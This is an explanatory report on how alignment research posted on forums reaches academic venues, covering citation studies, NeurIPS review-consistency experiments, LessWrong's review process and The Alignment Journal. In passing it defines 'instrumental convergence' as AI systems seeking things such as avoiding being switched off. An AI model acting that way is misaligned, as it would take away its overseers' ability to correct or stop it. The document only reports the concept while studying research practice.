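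Infra-Bayesianism took about five years to get from the first post to a journal, and the best-established papers are Kosoy's own. There is little sign so far that many specialists outside her circle have taken up the theory. Her titles use the specialists' word "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian", so the mathematics has reached them largely without its forum name. The name "Simulators" did spread, but hardly anyone tested that post's thesis.

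### Why is theory rare at the main conferences?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies only 27 of its 2,328 safety papers (1.2%) as agent foundations. The share is low partly because the count covered only the three main conferences, which excluded Kosoy's papers in a journal and at COLT. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so it might have missed a paper on bandits even at ICML, because a theorem on that topic doesn't look like safety research.

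The specialist venues also suit this work better. Kosoy's journal article is 75 pages long and her COLT paper is 38, while the three big conferences usually limit a paper's main text to about ten. A reviewer with several papers to assess in a few weeks is unlikely to check a long proof in an unfamiliar formalism, and may well mark the paper down for being hard to follow.

All three conferences accept purely theoretical papers, so a lack of experiments probably matters less than forum writers tend to assume. But an experiment helps a great deal when the idea is new to the reader. A short video of the CoinRun agent running past its coin shows the problem to someone who has never heard of inner alignment, while infra-Bayesianism had no comparable demonstration for years.

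Some of this work would also fail on quality. "Simulators" offered little evidence and no clear hypothesis to test, as critics on the forum pointed out. Even The Alignment Journal, a new venue that favours theory, wants conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". An idea can meet that standard without heavy mathematics, as Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law did with a few definitions.

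Theorists may also be submitting less. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which charts the field's history as a series of events, foundations and strategy made up 67% of events in 2005–2013 and only 6% in 2024–2026. The shift towards experiments is large, although the category includes strategy as well as theory, and a small share of a much larger field can still be a lot of work. The conference figures cover only accepted papers, so we can't tell how much of the shortage is due to reviewers and how much to authors not submitting.

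## What makes academics notice a post?

Some alignment research never reaches a conference because its authors don't submit it. David Krueger, the Cambridge academic who helped write up the CoinRun experiments for ICML, thought this was a mistake. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) condenses several conversations with safety researchers outside academia into a short dialogue. When Krueger urged them to publish at machine learning venues, they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn.

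Krueger replied that strangers with useful expertise might join in if they could follow the work, and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI improved. Funders could therefore make grants conditional on results that outsiders can read. Krueger also said, admitting this was cynical, that not publishing protects researchers from better-qualified competitors. Some commenters found this implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free. One thought it more likely that people exaggerate how much work it takes to write papers because they find the writing boring.

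The longest objection came from a commenter who had worked on alignment full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper. Turning even a short post into a paper can take about 150 hours, and the commenter thought aiming for a conference could halve some people's research output, especially if it changed which problems they chose. The commenter also pointed out that academics do read blogs, and that many machine learning papers come with a blog post for a wider audience. Some work has no audience outside its own field. Climate modellers, for example, need to write for each other in their own jargon.

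One commenter reached neuroscientists by writing posts about their work, emailing them questions and asking for comments on drafts. That probably works well, and Nanda's Othello post spread in a similar way. But another commenter replied that few people are so proactive, and that early-career researchers without a doctorate struggle to get academics to listen unless they have published something. David Manheim, who had converted posts himself, thought many posts weren't clear enough even for forum readers.

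Two people in the thread described how machine learning researchers react to forum posts. The first had shown some articles to researchers, some of whom had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't judge the argument because it wasn't tied closely enough to code or mathematics. The second, who worked in mainstream machine learning, found forum research harder to follow than papers and knew colleagues who agreed. These are anecdotes, but they suggest obstacles that we can compare with other evidence.

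### What machine learning researchers like to read

In a 2022 pilot survey, about 28 machine learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. The organisers picked the researchers at random from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Each researcher read or watched all eight introductions and scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

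Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts, ranked first. A talk by Vael Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by Sam Bowman, an academic in natural language processing, ranked next, followed by a forum post by John Schulman of OpenAI and an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. A blog post by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ranked last, although people in the effective altruism movement liked them.

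Blog posts and talks appeared at both ends of the ranking, so format seems to have mattered little. The more popular pieces were mostly technical and by machine learning researchers. Respondents complained about philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. However, the two least popular pieces also argued most directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so some readers may have disliked the conclusion more than the style. The sample was tiny. The organisers also gave respondents the texts, so we can't tell from the survey whether any of them would have found a forum post on their own.

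### Social media

Machine learning researchers can't read every paper in their field, and many let a few popular accounts on X, formerly Twitter, choose for them. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studies over 8,000 papers that two such accounts shared between 2018 and 2023. It matches each with one that neither account shared, from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors.

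| Account | Matched papers | Median citations if shared | Median citations if not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

Quality doesn't seem to explain all of the extra citations that shared papers received. In the 939 pairs where peer reviewers had scored both papers, the scores didn't differ detectably. Weissburg and colleagues also adjusted for quality. They took the gap between the percentages of shared and other papers that were highly cited, subtracted the gap between the percentages with high review scores, and attributed the rest to sharing. Before this adjustment, they estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was smaller but still clearly above zero.

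The adjustment works only if hidden advantages raise review scores as much as they raise citations. If the person running an account is good at spotting topics that are about to become fashionable, they would pick papers that get many citations but ordinary review scores, and the adjusted estimate would still be too high.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and in other sciences they have found much smaller effects. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) repeatedly took five new papers from a journal and tweeted about one of them, chosen at random. The 11 scientists who tweeted had an average of about 15,000 followers each. Downloads were 3.9 times as high on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the 110 promoted papers had 7% or 12% more citations than the 440 others, depending on the database, but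 this difference could easily be due to chance. In *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) followed 177 neurosurgery articles for four and a half years after a similar trial. Those promoted with a single tweet averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, a difference that could also be due to chance.

These trials give good reason to suspect that the matched comparison overstates the effect, but they don't refute Weissburg's result, because the promotion was weak. Each of Branch's tweets brought only about 18 clicks, and accounts that specialise in new machine learning papers presumably bring many more.

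Weissburg's data couldn't include forum posts, because the team identified papers by their links to arXiv or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers. Half of the shared papers had been on arXiv for less than a day. Releasing a preprint therefore lets these accounts pick up the work, but the data can't show how often they would choose an unknown author. AK shared papers by Sergey Levine, the Berkeley professor, more often than anyone else's.

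Nanda's grokking work is one direct example of a forum post that academics noticed. Academic interpretability researchers circulated it widely after a Twitter thread about it went viral, according to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). Chan was in a good position to know, having co-written the later paper on the grokking work.

### Author names

An episode at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, shows how much an author's name can matter when readers have too much to read. Anyone can submit a draft to the task force, and in the early 2000s it received about 80 a week. When staff were especially busy, their announcement emails replaced the authors' names with "et al.", though readers could still find the names by opening the draft.

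Simcoe and Waguespack compared drafts announced with and without names in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). Names accounted for up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. They had no such effect on drafts that had already been through a first selection. High-status authors also got more discussion on the mailing lists, which may have helped them improve their drafts. The forums also have open submission and public discussion, so an unknown author there probably benefits a lot from a recommendation by someone readers trust.

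Peer review can reduce this disadvantage if reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference published less where reviewers could see authors' names. The three main machine learning conferences hide the names, though a preprint can give them away. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that papers visible on arXiv during review for ICLR 2020 had a clear advantage if they came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT or Cornell, but not if they came from less prominent institutions. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed five years of ICLR, adjusting for more differences between papers, and found that preprints had at most a small effect on acceptance, with no significant difference between groups of authors. A preprint probably won't hurt an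 independent researcher's chances of acceptance, or help them much.

### Preprints, code and a good name

Preprints seem to help more with citations. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) found that computer science papers posted on arXiv before a top venue accepted them had 65% more citations in the following calendar year than papers posted afterwards. That figure adjusts for author influence, venue and time on arXiv, but not for the quality of the paper. It also covers only accepted papers, and most forum posts would never have been accepted.

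Papers that release code also tend to be cited more. In *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that papers with public code at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 had more than twice as many citations on average as those without. They warn that this is only a correlation. Well-funded teams may be more likely both to release code and to get cited. *GitScholar* (2026) reports that early reactions on GitHub predict later citations about as well as the authors' reputations do, though this doesn't show that the code caused the citations either.

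Released code clearly helped academics notice some forum posts, such as those on the logit lens and Othello-GPT. But it isn't essential, since other researchers replicated Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders without it.

A memorable name seems less useful by itself. "Glitch tokens" and "logit lens" both caught on, but Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts don't know some of the best-known terms in alignment. Of 111 respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and those who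 did were probably more interested in safety than most.

### Mentors and co-authors

Many of the successful cases, including the papers on grokking, the tuned lens, Othello and CoinRun, had academic co-authors. Academics know what reviewers expect, and their colleagues read their papers.

A few well-connected people can link whole research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* mapped co-authorship of papers at 12 conferences and found that 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. A similarly small group may connect the forums to academia, though nobody has mapped those connections.

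Mentoring programmes give newcomers access to such people. A researcher from MATS co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues with academics from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. MATS also led more conference papers on safety than any other organisation in the 2026 count, but it selects its fellows from many applicants, and some fellows would have published anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show how much the programme helps.

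### Reasons not to seek attention

Some researchers would rather academics and AI developers didn't notice their work. Hobbhahn and Chan considered whether publishing interpretability research might speed up dangerous capabilities. Understanding a network better usually makes it easier to improve, and the research most useful for safety may also be the most useful for improving networks. They knew of very few improvements that had come from interpreting particular networks, but they thought this might be because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help anyone.

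One recommendation was to publish most work widely and show the riskiest results only to a few trusted people at first. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted more secrecy, ideally with a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because the field needed more people, including academics, and he thought newcomers worried far too much about the risk. A beginner's first project without a mentor is unlikely to be good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough in capabilities. Stephen Casper argued that if a project is too risky to publish, it is often better not to work on it at all.

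The discussion began partly because of H3, a new design for language models that drew on interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 and a related paper would probably not speed up AI much, but still concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Chan thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

The argument is stronger for unpublished results than for forum posts, because staff at AI companies already read and write on the forums. Keeping a post off arXiv therefore mostly hides it from academics.

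### Survivorship bias

Nearly all the cases we know about are posts that academics noticed, because people rarely discuss the ones that academics ignored. This creates survivorship bias: if most of the noticed posts came with code, for example, that wouldn't show that code helped, because the ignored posts may have come with code just as often.

Suppose academics used 20 out of 1,000 posts, and 18 of those 20 had code. To tell whether code made a difference, we would also need to know how many of the other 980 had code.

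| | If 900 of the 1,000 posts had code | If 300 of the 1,000 posts had code |
|---|---|---|
| Used, among posts with code | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Used, among posts without code | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 700 (0.3%) |

Someone who studied only the 20 successes couldn't tell these two situations apart. The same is true of academic co-authors and catchy names.

A better study would start with every post from a given period that reports an experiment. Researchers could pair each post that became a preprint with one that didn't, matching them on subject, date, the author's position and karma. They would use karma from before the preprint appeared, since a successful paper can bring new voters to the post. They would then count the papers that cited the post, the preprint or both over the same number of years, excluding self-citations.

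Even this wouldn't fully separate the effect of the preprint from the quality of the post. A few strong votes can change a post's karma considerably, and authors probably convert the posts they expect academics to like. They also tend to add experiments when they convert a post, so the study would measure the effect of that work as well as the effect of being on arXiv.

Randomisation would solve the selection problem. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* proposes that conferences ask authors to agree in advance to put their drafts on arXiv if they are randomly selected. A funder could similarly invite authors to volunteer their posts and pay to convert a random half of them. The experiment would need many posts, since most would probably get few citations either way. With 550 papers, Branch and colleagues couldn't distinguish a 12% increase from chance.

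## How well do the forums check research, and does peer review do better?

A forum post that attracts few readers gets little checking, because nobody has to review it. The Alignment Forum's founders predicted "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal or conference could offer, in a passage that the EA Forum wiki quotes. The forum is faster, but how thoroughly a post gets checked depends on who happens to comment.

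### Comments and votes

Comments work best for catching mistakes that are visible in the post itself. Readers caught the one-sided comparison of layers in nostalgebraist's logit lens post and the missing citation in Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing. Both corrections still appear next to the original claims, where later readers can find them.

Commenters apparently missed the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens, which nobody seems to have measured until Belrose and colleagues did in 2023. Measuring it required a new experiment, and few commenters run experiments on somebody else's post.

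In *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), a discussion of how to set up a proper review process, Rohin Shah of DeepMind doubted that forum users would be good at detailed criticism. Shah predicted that reviewers would mostly repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, and thought typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Shah at first argued that reviewers would have to be better reasoners than the authors. When someone objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors, Shah accepted this but still didn't expect them to catch much.

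Much detailed checking happens in private. Shah gave feedback directly to authors, and guessed that writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work. Private feedback can improve a post, but readers can't tell whether the author got any. Another participant worried that authors mostly ask people who think like them, because criticism from anyone else is uncomfortable to get and hard to use.

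Karma adds little to this checking, since people can vote for a post just because they enjoyed it or agree with it. A careful but dull proof may get few votes, and therefore few readers who could check it.

### The yearly review

Each winter since late 2019, LessWrong users have also reassessed posts that are one to two years old. A LessWrong page describes this as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and any post with two positive votes moves on to a month of written reviews. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, in which each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, while a vote of strength 9 uses 45, so nobody can give the top score to more than 11 posts.

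The delay helps, because enthusiasm has faded by then and other researchers may have tested the claims. In the first round, *The Review Phase* asked reviewers to consider whether a post was "epistemically sound" and what it had added. The process can also lead authors to fix their work. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, rewrote a 2019 post about why AI systems might seek power when it came up for review.

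Few posts get this far, however, as the figures in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* show.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

These totals cover every subject on LessWrong, and many of the posts aren't research, so the share for alignment research may be higher. But a review can be a few sentences about how useful someone found the post, without any check of its results.

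The process also aims to find the best posts rather than the mistaken ones. A commenter on the December 2025 launch announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, suggested an "anti-review" of posts that were popular and turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another user noticed a perverse incentive, since a post needs a review to reach the final vote and a critic who writes the first one helps it qualify. However, whenever LessWrong features a post, it also shows any critical review of it that has at least 10 karma. According to *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the organisers extended the last round partly to get more in-depth reviews of the leading posts, "especially critical ones".

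### The 2021 trial

In 2021 three forum users, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, tried something closer to academic review. Shimi asked readers which Alignment Forum posts deserved a detailed report in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (adamShimi, 2021). The three then reviewed posts together and published the results, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process.

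They began with "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" by Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo imagined what developers could build with 2020's methods and a trillion times more computing power, and asked how likely they would be to build AI that transforms the world. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy implied about 50%. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who found 80% more plausible should, other things being equal, expect such AI sooner than Cotra did.

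Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021), in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, objected that the post's argument only worked if developers would soon have a trillion times more computing power, an assumption the post never defended. Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, replied that he didn't expect them to get anywhere close, and that the trillionfold increase was a thought experiment meant to change readers' estimates for much smaller increases. One of the reviewers then admitted misreading a key sentence. So the clearest error the public discussion caught was in the review, which all three reviewers had approved.

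The reviewers still thought the argument had a gap, and the debate about it was more useful than the original objection. Suppose a reader starts with the estimates in the first column below, and the post persuades them to raise from 50% to 80% the chance that a trillion-fold increase is enough. They can move those 30 percentage points in more than one way.

| Extra computing power needed | Before reading | Points spread in proportion | Points all moved to the middle |
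|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a million times | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| A million to a trillion times | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| More than a trillion times | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Kokotajlo favoured something like the proportional version, which makes transformative AI in the near future much more likely. A commenter argued that the right update depends on where the original 20% came from. If it was the chance of some surprising breakthrough, the commenter said, an argument about enormous computing power is no evidence about it, and the figure should hardly change. Kokotajlo thought that putting 60% in the middle range would be overconfident, but conceded that readers may know something about how the new evidence affects each range. The commenter agreed that the probability of the lowest range should rise a little.

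A conference author who got the same review might have had only a week to respond, and the misreading could have got the paper rejected if the reviewers hadn't changed their minds. On the forum, readers could follow the whole argument and judge for themselves.

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski of MIRI on how AI could learn norms from unreliable feedback. The reviewers objected to Demski's main example, learning a language, because language has no single correct usage. They also thought the technical ending belonged in a separate post and wanted more argument that the agenda mattered for safety. These are sensible editorial comments, but neither review repeated an experiment or worked through a proof, so the trial is little evidence about whether forum users could do that kind of checking. Nearly two years later, people on LessWrong were still discussing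 how to set up an official review process.

### Two committees for the same paper

Conferences do make sure that somebody reads each paper. At NeurIPS 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw the reviews. But the decision also depends on who the reviewers are. To measure how much, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2021 experiment, which was larger.

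| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The random rate for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts papers by lottery at the committees' average acceptance rate of 22.7%. The chance that exactly one of them accepts a given paper is then 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

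The 23% disagreement rate is low mainly because both committees rejected most papers. Out of every 100 papers in 2021, both committees accepted about 11, neither accepted 66, and they split on 23. Each committee accepted about 23 papers in total, and the other rejected roughly half of those. The result was almost the same in 2014. Rejections were more consistent. In 2021, each committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

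Some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that a senior reviewer had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But the committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum:

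score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal view of the paper

The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the correction for leniency, personal opinion made up about half of the variation (1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27)). *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates this kind of noise at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Its simulated committees of three reviewers disagree about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS 2021, so the problem is probably not limited to one conference.

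Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly, so they also looked at citations seven years later. Review scores had no detectable relationship with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones, although citations are a crude measure of a paper's value.

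The 2021 experiment also gives some evidence of how often reviewers miss serious errors. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, NeurIPS rejected only four for such a flaw, including one that a committee had picked for special mention. In two more cases, the committees couldn't agree whether a flaw was fatal. But the experiment couldn't reveal flaws that both committees missed.

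A rejection from NeurIPS is therefore fairly weak evidence that a forum author's work is bad, especially if the scores were close. ICLR evidently turned down Turner's paper on steering vectors, which academics have cited widely. Acceptance means several people have read the paper and found no obvious reason to reject it, which is more than most forum authors can show. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on karma, so we can't say whether forum votes are more consistent.

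### AI-written submissions and reviews

Language models have made both forum checking and peer review harder, because people can now produce text much faster than others can read it. LessWrong's AI-text detector and arXiv's monthly limit reduce the volume, but neither tests whether an argument is sound.

Conferences also have to deal with reviewers who use language models. The Alignment Journal's survey of recent experiments describes the compromise ICML adopted in 2026. One policy bans reviewers from using language models, while the other lets them use the models to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to form a judgment. Authors and reviewers each state which policy they prefer, and the conference matches them accordingly. Roughly 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and 30% the more permissive rule.

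AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and took under a day. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were poor at judging whether a paper was new or important, and they included some misreadings and a lot of nitpicking. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

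ICLR had tried a gentler approach in 2025, using a program to read more than 20,000 human reviews and privately suggest improvements, for instance where a reviewer had been vague or had missed something in the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews.

Forums could copy the AAAI experiment. At its price, reviewing every LessWrong post from 2024 would have cost less than $5,000. Such reviews might catch the kind of technical errors that Shah expected commenters to miss, but the survey measured people's opinions of AAAI's reviews, not how many of the reported errors were real.

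### The Alignment Journal

One participant in the 2023 discussion wanted a journal that would pay for careful reviews and deliver the first ones within two weeks. They wrote that even four months counted as fast at existing venues, and that few reviewers there knew much about alignment. The Alignment Journal, which is attempting something similar, argued in its April 2026 plans that forums spread research very quickly but often provide no deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". The low coverage of LessWrong's yearly review fits this claim.

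The editors plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, double for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. The editors think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

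The editors tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. Each paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each and $100 for a summary. The initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. Either the payments or the conference deadline could explain the promptness, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. When the editors described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

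The summary, or "reviewer abstract", is the more original idea. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs to help people decide whether to read the paper, and the journal publishes them beside the authors' abstract. For an ODYSSEY paper by Demski on decision theory, the reviewer Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that mathematicians might find the proofs "anticlimactic", but still recommended the paper to people who study how to evaluate decision theories. Readers would have learned none of this from a bare acceptance. However, authors who can't agree on the wording may withdraw their paper, which gives reviewers and editors a reason to soften it. Also, only accepted papers get these abstracts, whereas a critical comment on a forum stays public even if the post is bad.

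Most of the posts that made forum research well known would probably not qualify. The Alignment Journal wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Its editors decline several kinds of paper without review, including

- interpretability results that report what someone found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
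- tests of what models can do that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that mainly present a benchmark or dataset
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The glitch-token post would fail on the first of these, and the logit lens post might too. Infra-Bayesianism fits much better, and its co-inventor Vanessa Kosoy is one of the senior editors. The journal also welcomes negative results, such as refutations of published claims, and rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced AI systems.

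The journal doesn't accept a forum post alone. Authors must first put the paper on arXiv or one of four other repositories, such as PhilPapers for philosophy. The journal makes an exception when the appropriate repository doesn't take that type of paper. Without this exception, the rule could have shut out position papers, because arXiv's computer science section accepts them only after peer review. Authors still have to write a proper manuscript, so the journal saves them little of the work of converting a post.

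At first only invited authors could submit. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but by early December there was no clear public sign that they had done so or published a first paper.

### Errors that only a new experiment would reveal

Paying reviewers may get them to read more carefully, but they usually still won't repeat an experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot audit of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

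Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, coded all ten papers alone, and a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way. With no cases found in a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 28%. The measure also makes a low score likely, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of results nobody else has seen. Counting replications a few years after publication would be a fairer test.

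Replications are easier to publish on forums, where anyone can post one without persuading reviewers that it's new. Forum users replicated Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders and, in part, Anthropic's J-lens. But these were prominent results, and an obscure post is unlikely to attract anyone willing to spend weeks replicating it.

Even prominent results can go a long time without an important test. A comparison with random models cast doubt on the quality scores of sparse autoencoders only in 2025, after ICLR had published the paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues. A reviewer who remembered the similar problem with probes could have asked for that comparison, but a conference can't guarantee that any of a paper's three or four reviewers will, and a forum post may have no reviewer at all.
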